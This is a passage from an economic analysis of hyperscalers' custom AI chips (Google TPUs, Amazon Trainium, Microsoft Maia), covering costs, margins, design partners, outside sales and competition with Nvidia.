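Nvidia's prices don't appear among the reasons. Google had a huge amount of steady work of its own, and the break-even formula favours making a chip in that situation. Moving the work to a new chip was also fairly easy. Google's engineers wrote their models in TensorFlow, the company's own programming framework, and the six programs that Jouppi and colleagues chose to represent 95% of Google's inference work each had at most 1,500 lines of code.

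The core of the chip is a grid of 65,536 small circuits that each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. Numbers flow from one circuit to the next, so the chip rarely has to fetch them from memory, which would use far more power than the arithmetic. The designers left out most of the features that make general-purpose chips faster on average but less predictable. Google needed predictable response times because its users were waiting for an answer. Response-time limits kept Nvidia's K80 GPU from working at full capacity, and it ran these programs only a little faster than an Intel processor.

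Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU at about 15 to 30 times the speed of the K80 and the Intel processor, with 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. Google chose the chips and programs for the comparison. It excluded Nvidia's newer Maxwell chips because they lacked the memory error protection its data centres required, and it ran the K80 without its faster "Boost" mode. Even if these choices understated Nvidia's speed by a factor of three, the TPU would still have been at least five times as fast on the work it was built for.

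### From inference to training

The first TPU was poorly suited to training because it worked on whole numbers, while nearly all training used floating-point numbers, which can represent very large and very small values. The first TPU that could train models dates from 2017, according to a sample report in one of Google's developer tutorials. Training a large model means splitting the work across many chips that constantly exchange results, so Google also connected TPUs in increasingly large groups. The tutorial lists a maximum of 512 chips for the 2017 version and 8,960 for the v5p version of 2023.

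Google later split its TPU line into cheaper chips, mainly for inference, and larger ones for training. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that production of each type switches quickly from one generation to the next, while Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Google's seventh generation, Ironwood, became available in November 2025.

In April 2026 Google announced two eighth-generation chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* lists 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for the 8t and 288 for the 8i, which also has three times as much memory on the processor itself. The 8t does about 25% more arithmetic per second than the 8i. The extra memory suits inference, where memory speed usually matters more than arithmetic. According to Google Cloud, one network can link more than 134,000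 8t chips, and a single training run can use more than a million TPUs.

Google added two more systems in November, the 8i Max for very long inputs and the 8tx for confidential inference. According to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026), this was the first time the company had introduced four new TPU systems in a single year. Each extra design adds one-off costs that Google has to spread over its chips.

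### Broadcom and the newer partners

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom does the physical design, places the manufacturing orders with TSMC and sells the finished chips to Google. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the price as gross margin, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%. At 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to make would cost Google $2,500, a smaller mark-up than Nvidia's.

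By the hold-up argument in Section 2, an experienced buyer in this position will look for a second design partner, and Google has done so. ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026) links to earlier reports on the Russian site that Broadcom's fees pushed Google to the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, and that Google ordered packaging for 3 million TPUs from Intel because TSMC could not meet demand. If the Intel report is right, Google is also looking for alternatives in packaging, where a second design partner would not help.

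Marvell joined in August 2026, agreeing to help design custom chips for the TPU family. The deal included a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for about 59 million shares at $206.58 each. Marvell more likely issued the warrant to Google, because suppliers usually give warrants to their large customers, although Hart (2026) reports the reverse in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*. If Marvell did issue it, the $12.2 billion is what Google would pay to buy all the shares, and doesn't indicate the size of its chip orders. Such a warrant would let Google recover part of Marvell's mark-up, because Google would gain if its own orders raised Marvell's share price.

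### How much of Google's capacity is TPUs

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google had computing capacity equal to about 5 million H100s, and that all TPUs together were equal to almost 4 million. Google had not yet delivered any TPUs to customers' own data centres, so nearly all of them belonged to Google. On these estimates, TPUs made up a little under four-fifths of its capacity.

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the number from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, and its executives said roughly 65% of it, or about $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of that to Google. As a check, it scaled up Google's estimated 2024 TPU spending of $7–7.5 billion by the growth in the company's total capital spending and got $12–13 billion. It then divides the spending by an estimated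 price per chip, which depends on the manufacturing cost, Broadcom's margin and the mix of generations.

The estimate depends heavily on Broadcom's margin. If Broadcom kept 50% instead of 60%, each chip would have cost Google a fifth less, and the same spending would have bought 25% more chips. At 65%, it would have bought about 12% fewer. The mix of chip generations is also uncertain because it is based largely on conversations with experts. The method counts all the chips Broadcom produced, including any not yet installed. Epoch AI considers the conversion to H100-equivalents approximate, and more accurate for training than for other work.

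Even with errors of this size, TPUs would still make up most of Google's capacity.

### What a TPU costs next to an Nvidia chip

Epoch AI's estimates for each generation cover the chip module but not networking. The dates are when each generation first became available, usually as a preview on Google's cloud.

| TPU version | Available from | Manufacturing cost | Median price to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
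| v4i | early 2020 | $700–1,100 | $2,300 |
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 |

One research firm put the price of Ironwood at $8,000, while other reports gave $12,000 and $13,000. Epoch AI estimates a price of $38,000–49,000 for Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the company's sales when Ironwood entered production. The slightly older B200 cost Nvidia about $6,400 to make, not much more than an Ironwood costs to make, so most of the difference in price is margin.

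By the break-even formula from section 2, an Ironwood chip at $12,000 is cheaper than a B300 at roughly $43,000 if it does more than about 28% of the B300's work. A design cost of $500 million would hardly change this, since it would be only about 4% of what Google spent on TPUs in 2025. The true threshold is higher, because Google pays separately for networking and needs more units of a slower chip, which take up more power and space. Still, a TPU can be much worse than an Nvidia chip and save Google money.

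In September 2026 Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that the company offers 2.7 times better price-performance for training and 80% better for inference, and said that this sets it apart from other providers. NAND Research's *Google Cloud* gives the same two numbers as comparisons of the 8t and 8i with Google's own Ironwood. They show how fast the TPU is improving, but customers can't use them to work out its advantage over Nvidia, which has also released a new generation.

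### From renting to selling

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them through Google Cloud. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling them to AI laboratories, financial trading firms and users of high-performance computing. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that the first TPUs reached customers' own data centres in the second quarter of the year. Google booked only a small amount of revenue from them and expected much more in 2027. Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, is one of the direct customers.

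Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.71 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth but gave no figure. He said the "vast majority" of revenue came from Google's cloud platform and that growth was very strong even without the TPU sales.

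A Morgan Stanley forecast quoted by ServerNews allows a rough guess at the size of the contribution. The bank expects Google to sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPUs, measured by the power they draw, in the second half of 2026, then 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. It forecasts revenue of $84 billion for 2027 and $108 billion for 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. At that price, sales in the second half of 2026 would come to about $8 billion. If half of that fell in the third quarter, TPU systems brought in 13% of Google Cloud's revenue and about a quarter of its growth over the year.

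Morgan Stanley expects a gross margin of 30% on these sales, far below Nvidia's. Google's managers warned in July that TPU sales would lower the cloud division's margin in the short term, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The division's operating margin nevertheless rose from 24% to 36% over the year to the third quarter.

An outside buyer pays both Broadcom's mark-up and Google's, an example of double marginalisation. If Broadcom's margin is 60% and Google's is 30%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for about $3,570. At Nvidia's margin of roughly 75%, the same chip would sell for $4,000. These figures are approximate, because a TPU system includes networking and other parts with different margins. Even so, much of the saving Google makes on its own TPUs would probably not reach a company that buys them from Google.

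### Blackstone and Oracle

In May 2026 Google and the American investment company Blackstone announced a joint venture to rent out TPUs. Campbell's *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* describes a promise to spend $5 billion on 500 megawatts of TPUs. This can only be a first instalment, since 500 megawatts would cost about $13 billion at Morgan Stanley's price, excluding buildings. Reuters put the full investment at up to $25 billion including debt, according to 李's *AI算力投资再加码，黑石据称准备大幅提高谷歌TPU采购量* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The same article cites a report that Blackstone now wants several times as many TPUs as it first planned.

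The venture took the name Crux AI in September. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive, runs it (ServerNews, *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим*, 2026). Google owns a minority stake and has a $16.8 billion contract with the company, according to Rijo's analysis of the quarterly filing by Google's parent, Alphabet (*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026). The contract accounts for about 3% of Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog of signed business. Meta is close to leasing about three-quarters of Crux AI's planned 2027 capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (*Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, 2026).

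Oracle is a TPU distributor that Google does not partly own. Oracle (2026) announced on 27 October that it would offer TPUs through its own cloud. Google had never before supplied the chips to another hyperscaler, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*. Oracle will start installing them in 2027 and connect them to the rest of its data centres with its own networking. It also plans to offer chips from Cerebras and OpenAI. The companies have not disclosed the capacity, the prices or which TPU models Oracle will get, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026).

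By the test in section 1, Google has become a new seller of chips, because customers can now put TPUs in their own data centres. They can also avoid Google's cloud by renting TPUs from Oracle or Crux AI. But Google is still the only source of TPUs and decides how many Oracle and Crux AI receive, so customers whose software depends on TPUs can't switch to another supplier.

### How well Stigler's prediction fits

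Google's early history fits Stigler's account of young industries well. In 2013 the chips on sale were a poor match for Google's speech models, so it built its own. The later step in Stigler's account, in which independent specialists take over, has happened only in part. Google now sells TPU hardware to others, but the design team is still inside Google, which uses more TPUs than any other company.

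Profit is a more convincing reason for Google to sell TPUs than spreading the design cost over more chips, the usual reason for a company like this to sell to outsiders. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies that TPU sales would earn a gross profit of about $25 billion in 2027. Google also says that demand for AI computing exceeds what any single cloud provider can house, so selling through Oracle and Crux AI lets it earn money from data centres it did not have to build. Spreading the design cost can't explain much of the decision because one-off costs are a few percent of Google's spending, so doubling its volume would save little, although four designs a year weaken this point somewhat.

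Other companies also had to be able to use the chip. Google's engineers could write their programs for the TPU from the start, but those companies had built theirs around Nvidia's GPUs. Google now supports PyTorch, a widely used AI programming framework, directly on TPUs. Google had about 100 TPU customers by the autumn of 2026, and Kurian says the large ones start by renting TPUs on Google's cloud. Renting lets them test their software before they buy hardware, which eases the coordination problem that de Fontenay and Hogendorn described.

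### Selling to competitors

Google competes with some of its TPU customers but has not refused to supply them. It sells TPUs to Anthropic. Meta, which also develops its own models, is reportedly negotiating for TPUs from both Crux AI and Google Cloud. This is strong evidence against outright foreclosure.

Google keeps most of its chips. Pichai said in July that the first priority was "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier" of AI development. Google's main products, including Search, YouTube and the cloud service, come next. A rival that wants more TPUs than Google can spare will therefore have to wait, whatever Google's motive.

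While chips are scarce, every TPU that Google sells is one its own researchers can't use, so even a company with no interest in hurting competitors would serve itself first. Giving itself priority doesn't alone amount to foreclosure. Google's incentive to foreclose also looks weak while rivals can buy from Nvidia, though that incentive would grow if they rebuilt their software around TPUs.

The case will be easier to judge when supply catches up with demand. If Google then still delayed its newest generation for rival developers but not for banks and retailers, scarcity would no longer explain the delay. Knowing which models the Oracle agreement covers, which has not been disclosed, could also help.

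### Why Google still buys Nvidia chips

Google evidently paid Nvidia about as much as it paid for TPUs in 2025, and probably more, although TPUs supplied most of its capacity. Google accounted for an estimated 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $131.4 billion in the nine months to October 2025. At that share, Google would have paid Nvidia about $11.8 billion in those nine months, including some networking, compared with $12–13 billion for TPU chips in the whole of 2025.

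Much of this spending serves cloud customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips. A cloud provider that offered only TPUs would lose those customers to Amazon or Microsoft. Google Cloud sells access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems alongside the TPU 8t and 8i. Converge Digest's *Google unveils 8th gen TPUs AI Hypercomputer with million scale clusters* describes the strategy as letting customers choose the best chip for each job.

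Google also uses GPUs. Pichai said in July that the company was using both GPUs and TPUs, mainly to serve its models to users. One likely reason is that Google can't get as many TPUs as it wants. It has also rented computing capacity from companies such as SpaceX to meet demand from large customers. That capacity is expensive in the short run, but Google's managers expect it to pay off over time. When chips are this scarce, a company with a cheaper chip of its own will still buy Nvidia's, as long as the computing earns more than the GPU costs.

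## Amazon and the Trainium chip

### Annapurna Labs and Graviton

Amazon acquired its chip design team by buying Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli company, in 2015, whereas Google built up its own. Annapurna now designs three families of chips for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Nitro cards handle networking and security inside AWS servers, Graviton is a general-purpose processor, and Trainium is an AI accelerator.

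Amazon learned from Graviton, which it introduced in 2018, that its own chip could take business from a large supplier. Until then, virtually all AWS customers ran their programs on Intel processors, according to a shareholder letter by Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive (Amazon, 2026). Jassy wrote that Graviton has up to 40% better price-performance (work done per dollar) than processors of the type Intel makes, and that 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of EC2, AWS's server-rental service, use it. The 98% figure doesn't measure how much of their work these customers have moved to Graviton. A better sign of demand is that two large customers each asked to buy all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026. Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

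Jassy expects Trainium to follow the same path. However, while companies can usually move an ordinary program to a new processor with modest changes, many AI programs depend on software that Nvidia wrote for its own chips. *Amazon Plans to Rival Nvidia With Its Own AI Chips*, a Bloomberg feature from late 2024, suggests that designing a reliable AI chip may be easier than writing the software that makes it useful to many kinds of customers.

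### One very large customer

By late 2024 Amazon had designed two generations of AI chips without becoming a serious rival to Nvidia. Industry insiders called the third, Trainium2, a "make-or-break moment", according to GZERO Media's *Amazon's grand chip plans*. Amazon already had one important customer for it, Anthropic. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, bringing its total to $8 billion, and Anthropic agreed as part of the deal to keep using Trainium.

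A month later the two companies announced Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips for training Anthropic's Claude models. They said it would have five times the performance of the GPU clusters used to train the Claude 3 generation. By October 2025 the cluster had 500,000 chips, and Jassy planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025).

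Tom Brown of Anthropic told Semafor that Trainium took time to learn and that designing models for more than one kind of chip is a "huge cost". One attraction for Anthropic was that Amazon agreed to open up Trainium's instruction set, the lowest-level commands that control a chip. Nvidia tries to hide its instruction set, so Anthropic had hired engineers to work it out.

Rainier showed that a leading AI developer could train its models on Trainium at very large scale. It was weaker evidence of what other customers would choose, because Amazon owns part of Anthropic and had tied an investment to the chip. Jassy said in October 2025 that a small number of large customers used most of the Trainium2 capacity. In December, Bloomberg reported in an article carried by The Edge Singapore that Amazon had announced few other major customers, which made it hard for analysts to judge the chip. Anthropic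 was also buying computing capacity on Google's TPUs.

### Selling capacity before it exists

Amazon launched Trainium3 and announced Trainium4 in December 2025. It had installed Trainium3 in only a few data centres by then, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Rushes Out Latest AI Chip to Take On Nvidia, Google* (2025). The table gives Amazon's own comparisons and its account of demand in spring 2026. The Trainium4 figures come from a speech by Matt Garman, the head of AWS, which Haranas quotes in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (2026).

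| Chip | Available from | Amazon's comparison | Demand, according to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | December 2024 | about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs | largely sold out |
| Trainium3 | December 2025, in volume from early 2026 | 30–40% better price-performance than Trainium2 | nearly fully subscribed |
| Trainium4 | second half of 2027 | 10 times the 4-bit arithmetic, 5 times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory of Trainium3 | much of it reserved |

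In December 2026 Amazon added the Trainium3SR, a variant for generating text quickly. A language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one piece at a time, which mostly takes fast memory. Trainium3 handles the prompt, and a new chip with memory built into the processor generates the answer. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) gives Amazon's figures for its new model, Ergo, which produces 400 tokens (pieces of words) a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. Amazon says similar models usually produce fewer than 200. That comparison with other models doesn't isolate the chip's effect, since Amazon designed both Ergo and the hardware.

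The largest reservations come from two AI developers. In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) announced that OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to 5 gigawatts. In his remarks on the results, Jassy put total revenue commitments for Trainium at more than $225 billion (Amazon, 2026). AWS's total backlog of signed business was $496 billion three months later, so if it includes all of those commitments, Trainium accounts for almost half of it.

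In October Jassy said that commitments to Trainium had risen more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍 (2026), *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. If the total was still around $225 billion, it had been about $11 billion a year earlier.

Selling out is weak evidence of a chip's quality when nearly all AI computing is scarce. Jassy reported in October that AWS was charging more for short-term use of the previous Trainium generation than in the first half of the year, which suggests that customers were buying whatever computing was available. Reservations of Trainium4 are somewhat better evidence, because customers made them more than a year ahead. But Anthropic and OpenAI need so much computing that they would probably reserve several companies' chips anyway.

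### What Amazon says it saves

With 30% better price-performance, a customer gets the same work for about 23% less money. Jassy didn't say which GPUs he compared Trainium2 with, or on which jobs. AWS sets the rental prices of both its Trainium servers and its Nvidia servers, so it could widen the advantage by accepting a lower margin on Trainium, without improving the chip.

Jassy also wrote that he expects Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon "tens of billions of capex dollars per year" and to provide an operating margin advantage of "several hundred basis points" over relying on other companies' chips for inference. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so an advantage of 300 basis points would give AWS an extra $3 of operating profit on every $100 of revenue. Both claims are forecasts, and Amazon is the only source for them.

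The Next Platform roughly assumes that data centres cost about $50 billion per gigawatt with Nvidia hardware and perhaps $37 billion with chips like Trainium, a difference of $13 billion. Amazon would therefore have to install about 1.5 gigawatts of Trainium a year to save $20 billion in capital costs. If Anthropic takes its full 5 gigawatts and the two developers' capacity arrives over five years, they alone would account for 1.4 gigawatts a year. The claimed saving is plausible on these numbers, but Amazon would save nothing if a gigawatt of Trainium did less than 74% of the work of a gigawatt of Nvidia hardware.

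The two forecasts are also consistent with each other. Amazon expects servers to last five to six years, so saving $20 billion every year would eventually cut its annual depreciation by the same amount. If AWS grows by 40% a year for two years, as Jassy expects, its annual revenue will be about $360 billion, and $20 billion is roughly 550 basis points of that. AWS would gain all 550 basis points in margin only if it passed none of the saving on to customers.

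Amazon already passes some of its chip savings on to customers. Jassy said customers saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 by using Graviton and Trainium, though he didn't separate the two chips or explain the calculation. He also credited Amazon's ownership of its chips with lowering AWS's costs, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). AWS's operating margin rose from 34.6% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 38.7% a year later, but Amazon hasn't said how much of the increase came from Trainium.

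Higher prices from suppliers can also offset some of the saving. In July 2026 Amazon raised its forecast of capital spending for the year from about $200 billion to $220 billion, which Jassy attributed to the cost of memory, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). The increase of about $20 billion covers all of Amazon's equipment, including its Nvidia servers, but it is as large as the smallest saving that "tens of billions" could mean.

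### One business, two run rates

In spring 2026 Jassy said that Amazon's chip business, which includes Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, had an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $20 billion. He said the figure would be about $50 billion if the business stood alone and sold the chips it made that year to AWS and other companies.

The first figure is rental revenue, which AWS earns on each chip over several years. A merchant such as Nvidia records the full price of a chip as revenue at the time of sale. The difference is large in a fast-growing business because most of the chips are new and have earned little rent so far.

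Suppose a company makes one chip in its first year, two in its second and four in its third. It can sell each chip for $20,000 or rent it out for $6,000 a year for five years. In the third year it would earn $80,000 by selling that year's four chips, but only $42,000 by renting out all seven. If it then kept making four chips a year, it would eventually have 20 chips on rent, earning $120,000 a year, while selling four a year would still earn $80,000. Renting earns more in the long run because the rent also pays for the building, the electricity and the service. Amazon's $50 billion figure for selling its chips is larger than its $20 billion figure for renting them out mainly because its production has grown so quickly.

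The larger figure, $50 billion, also depends on a hypothetical sale price. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis of $20,000–25,000 for a Trainium3 chip, compared with about $53,000 for a comparable Nvidia GB200. Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 2.25 million a year. Slightly more than half of the AI chips it received in the year to spring 2026 were Trainiums. At SemiAnalysis's price, half of 2.25 million chips would be worth $23–28 billion. The rest of the $50 billion would have to come from Graviton and Nitro, from a higher share of Trainium, or from charging for complete systems.

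Jassy's statement that Amazon has one of the world's three largest data-centre chip businesses also seems to rest on the $50 billion figure. TechSpot estimates that the business could reach $100 billion by the time outside sales begin. But most of that would be Amazon selling chips to itself, and companies exclude such internal sales from their reported revenue. In July, Amazon's reported chip revenue was running at a little over $25 billion a year.

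Estimates of Nvidia's market share have the same problem, and they are lowest when analysts value Amazon's chips at the price an outside buyer might pay.

### Evidence from outside Amazon

Fortune (2025) described Amazon's AI chips as solid and cost-efficient, and said that analysts considered them about a generation behind Nvidia's. At SemiAnalysis's prices, though, a Trainium3 needs to do only about 38–47% as much work as a GB200 to cost less per unit of computing, not counting power and networking.

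The best independent evidence so far appeared in December 2026. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) reported that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on InferenceX, a benchmark run by their firm, SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Amazon "has finally proven itself". The benchmark tests inference, not training, and its result depends on the cost assigned to each chip as well as its speed.

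In the same week, AWS began renting out servers with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, which Garman said have two and a half times the inference performance of the GB300. Unless they also cost two and a half times as much, Trainium3's advantage over them is smaller than its advantage over the GB300, and may have disappeared. Trainium4 won't reach customers until the second half of 2027, so Amazon is still competing mainly on price with Nvidia's previous generation.

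Software is the other obstacle. One of Amazon's two ways to program Trainium gives engineers direct control over the order of operations and the use of memory, which Anthropic and OpenAI need to get the last 5% of performance. On 500,000 chips, a 5% gain is worth 25,000 extra chips, or about $500 million at SemiAnalysis's lower price for Trainium3. On 1,000 chips, it is worth about $1 million, which would pay for only a few engineers.

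Smaller customers can use TorchNeuron, which Amazon released in October 2026. It runs programs written in PyTorch on Trainium after a single change of settings, according to Schultz (2026), *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, an article on Amazon's own website. TorchNeuron cuts the one-off cost of switching, but the resulting code may not be fully efficient. In the break-even formula, that would mean a lower *q*, the share of a merchant chip's work that Trainium can do.

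Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, began moving one model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from several Amazon employees and a large number of AI agents. Its co-founder was surprised by how quickly the software was improving, but the company still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. Amazon has agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart AI, which makes tools for moving software between chips. Three months earlier, Jassy had named Decart as one of the start-ups adopting Trainium.

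Amazon can avoid the problem when it chooses the chip itself. Customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, pay for the model's output and don't have to write code for any particular chip. Jassy says most of Bedrock's inference runs on Trainium. This inference is steady, well-understood work that suits partial integration. Inference overall now brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue.

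Many other customers still want Nvidia chips. Gardizy's *Amazon Tries to Lure Cloud Customers Away From Nvidia* describes renting out Nvidia servers as the main way Amazon and other cloud companies make money from AI. The Next Platform guessed in late 2025 that about 35% of Amazon's spending on AI hardware went to Trainium and 65% to GPUs. Amazon announced in spring 2026 that it would install more than 1 million Nvidia GPUs, and in December Garman promised 2 million more over two years. That is about a million GPUs a year, roughly as many as the Trainium chips Amazon received in the year to spring 2026. Jassy expects some customers to stay with Nvidia for the foreseeable future.

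### Selling Trainium outside AWS

So far, customers have been able to use Trainium only by renting it from AWS. In his letter Jassy called it "quite possible" that Amazon would sell racks of its chips, and in July he said there was "a real chance" of it. On 29 October he announced that outside sales would start at the end of 2027 and said that customers kept asking for the chips. Amazon plans to start with complete systems for customers to install in their own data centres, and it may later sell Graviton processors too. Xie and colleagues expect the first chip on sale to be Trainium3.

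Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, says the main challenge is getting enough manufacturing capacity from TSMC. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) also connects the decision to TSMC's capacity. Customers have already reserved much of what Amazon can make. Jassy said in July that AWS would be unable to meet all the demand in 2026 and probably in 2027, so each system sold to an outsider during that time would leave AWS with one fewer to rent out.

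Amazon also has practical work to finish. Annapurna designed Trainium for AWS's buildings and networks, and its engineers are now testing the chips in data centres that AWS didn't build and with other companies' networking equipment. DeSantis has rehired Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to work out a sales strategy. The date may also suit Amazon because Trainium4 should be going into AWS's data centres by then, which could free some Trainium3 production for outside customers.

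A reorganisation at Amazon made outside sales easier. In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a group under DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account. Managers judged on Annapurna's profit have a reason to look for customers beyond AWS, even when those customers compete with AWS.

Xie and colleagues think Amazon can undercut other chip sellers because their mark-ups are so large. Amazon hasn't said what margin it will take. When a Morgan Stanley analyst asked Jassy in July how the return on selling Trainium would compare with the return on using it in AWS, he talked about demand and didn't make the comparison. If chips are the scarce input, renting them out is probably more profitable than selling them, since AWS can find customers for every Trainium it installs and also sells those customers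 storage and other services. Selling chips makes more sense, as it does for Google, if Amazon runs short of power and buildings before it runs short of chips.

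## Microsoft and the Maia chip

### A late start

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, the Maia 100, in November 2023, eight years after Google began using TPUs and Amazon bought Annapurna Labs. According to SemiAnalysis, Microsoft presented the chip, also known as Athena, on the same day as the Cobalt 100, a general-purpose processor. In *Satya Nadella instructed Microsoft to design its own silicon chip*, Hetzner (2023) raised the possibility that Maia would end Nvidia's hold on the market.

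Microsoft intended the Maia 100 to power its Copilot assistant and the service that offers OpenAI's models on its cloud, Azure, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator*. Rani Borkar, who runs Azure's hardware business, wrote in 2024 that the Maia 100 was the first chip to use Microscaling, a family of compact number formats. But Microsoft had published the standard jointly with Nvidia, AMD and others, so competitors could adopt it too.

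The Maia 100 replaced very little Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, which implies that it paid Nvidia about $27.6 billion in the nine months to October. A 2% discount on that sum would have covered a design cost of $500 million, so Microsoft could have recovered the cost of a chip it hardly used if the threat of switching to it helped negotiate lower prices from Nvidia.

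### The delay

Microsoft planned to have the next chip, code-named Braga, ready in mid-2025, but it slipped into 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* repeats a report by The Information that Braga was delayed because OpenAI had asked for design changes, simulations of the chip were unstable, and many of the designers had left.

The first cause is hard to avoid because designers must decide how to balance arithmetic and memory long before they know exactly which models the chip will run. If the main user asks for changes along the way, the chip may suit that user's models better, but it will come later.

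Microsoft made up some time after the design stage, when the reported problems had occurred. In the January 2026 announcement of the Maia 200, Scott Guthrie, the head of Microsoft's cloud business, said that engineers had AI models running within days of receiving the first packaged chips and installed the first rack in a data centre in less than half the time comparable programmes took.

### Maia 200 at work

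Microsoft began using the Maia 200 in an Iowa data centre in January 2026. TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, and it has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Microsoft designed it for inference and compared it mostly with chips designed by other large buyers, claiming three times the peak 4-bit performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and higher 8-bit performance than Google's Ironwood.

Microsoft claimed that the chip delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware the company then owned. That is a more useful figure than these peak rates, but Microsoft didn't name the hardware or explain how it counted the cost.

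By October the chip was in use in the United States, Europe and Australia. It ran Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own MAI models and some open-source models, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026). Guthrie expected GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and Foundry, Azure's service for building with AI models, to follow by the end of the year. Most of Microsoft's inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs, Sina Finance reported in October.

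As with Amazon's Bedrock, the owner of these services can choose the chip without involving the customer, unless the customer is a developer who writes their own code. Reuters' *Microsoft rolls out next generation of AI chips, aims at Nvidia's software* (2026) describes the programming tools that came with the Maia 200 as a challenge to one of Nvidia's main advantages. The tools support PyTorch, and Microsoft offered them to developers, start-ups and academics as a preview. But Microsoft doesn't sell the chip, so it has not become a new supplier as Google has.

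### A million chips in 2027

In August 2026, Microsoft was talking with TSMC about manufacturing more than 300,000 of its next-generation Maia 300 chips for delivery in 2027, according to The Next Web (2026). Two months later, Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026) put the number for 2027 at potentially more than a million. Guthrie called Maia "a foundational element" of the company's AI infrastructure, as quoted in McCallion's *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative* (2026). Microsoft wants Maia to become the main hardware for inference in its own products.

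A rack of 96 Maia 300 chips draws about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip. A million of them would draw about 1.7 gigawatts before cooling, and 300,000 about half a gigawatt. At The Next Platform's rough price of $37 billion per gigawatt for data centres with custom chips, the million-chip deployment would cost about $64 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $175 billion on all its capital projects in 2026, so it could afford this, but TSMC would also have to find the capacity. The chip's main computing parts use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, the newest used by the accelerators in this comparison.

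Microsoft says the Maia 300, its third chip, will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which it didn't name. If it meant Nvidia's GB300, whose rack holds 72 GPUs and draws 142 kilowatts, each Maia 300 would produce about 23% more tokens than a GB300 GPU while using 12% less power.

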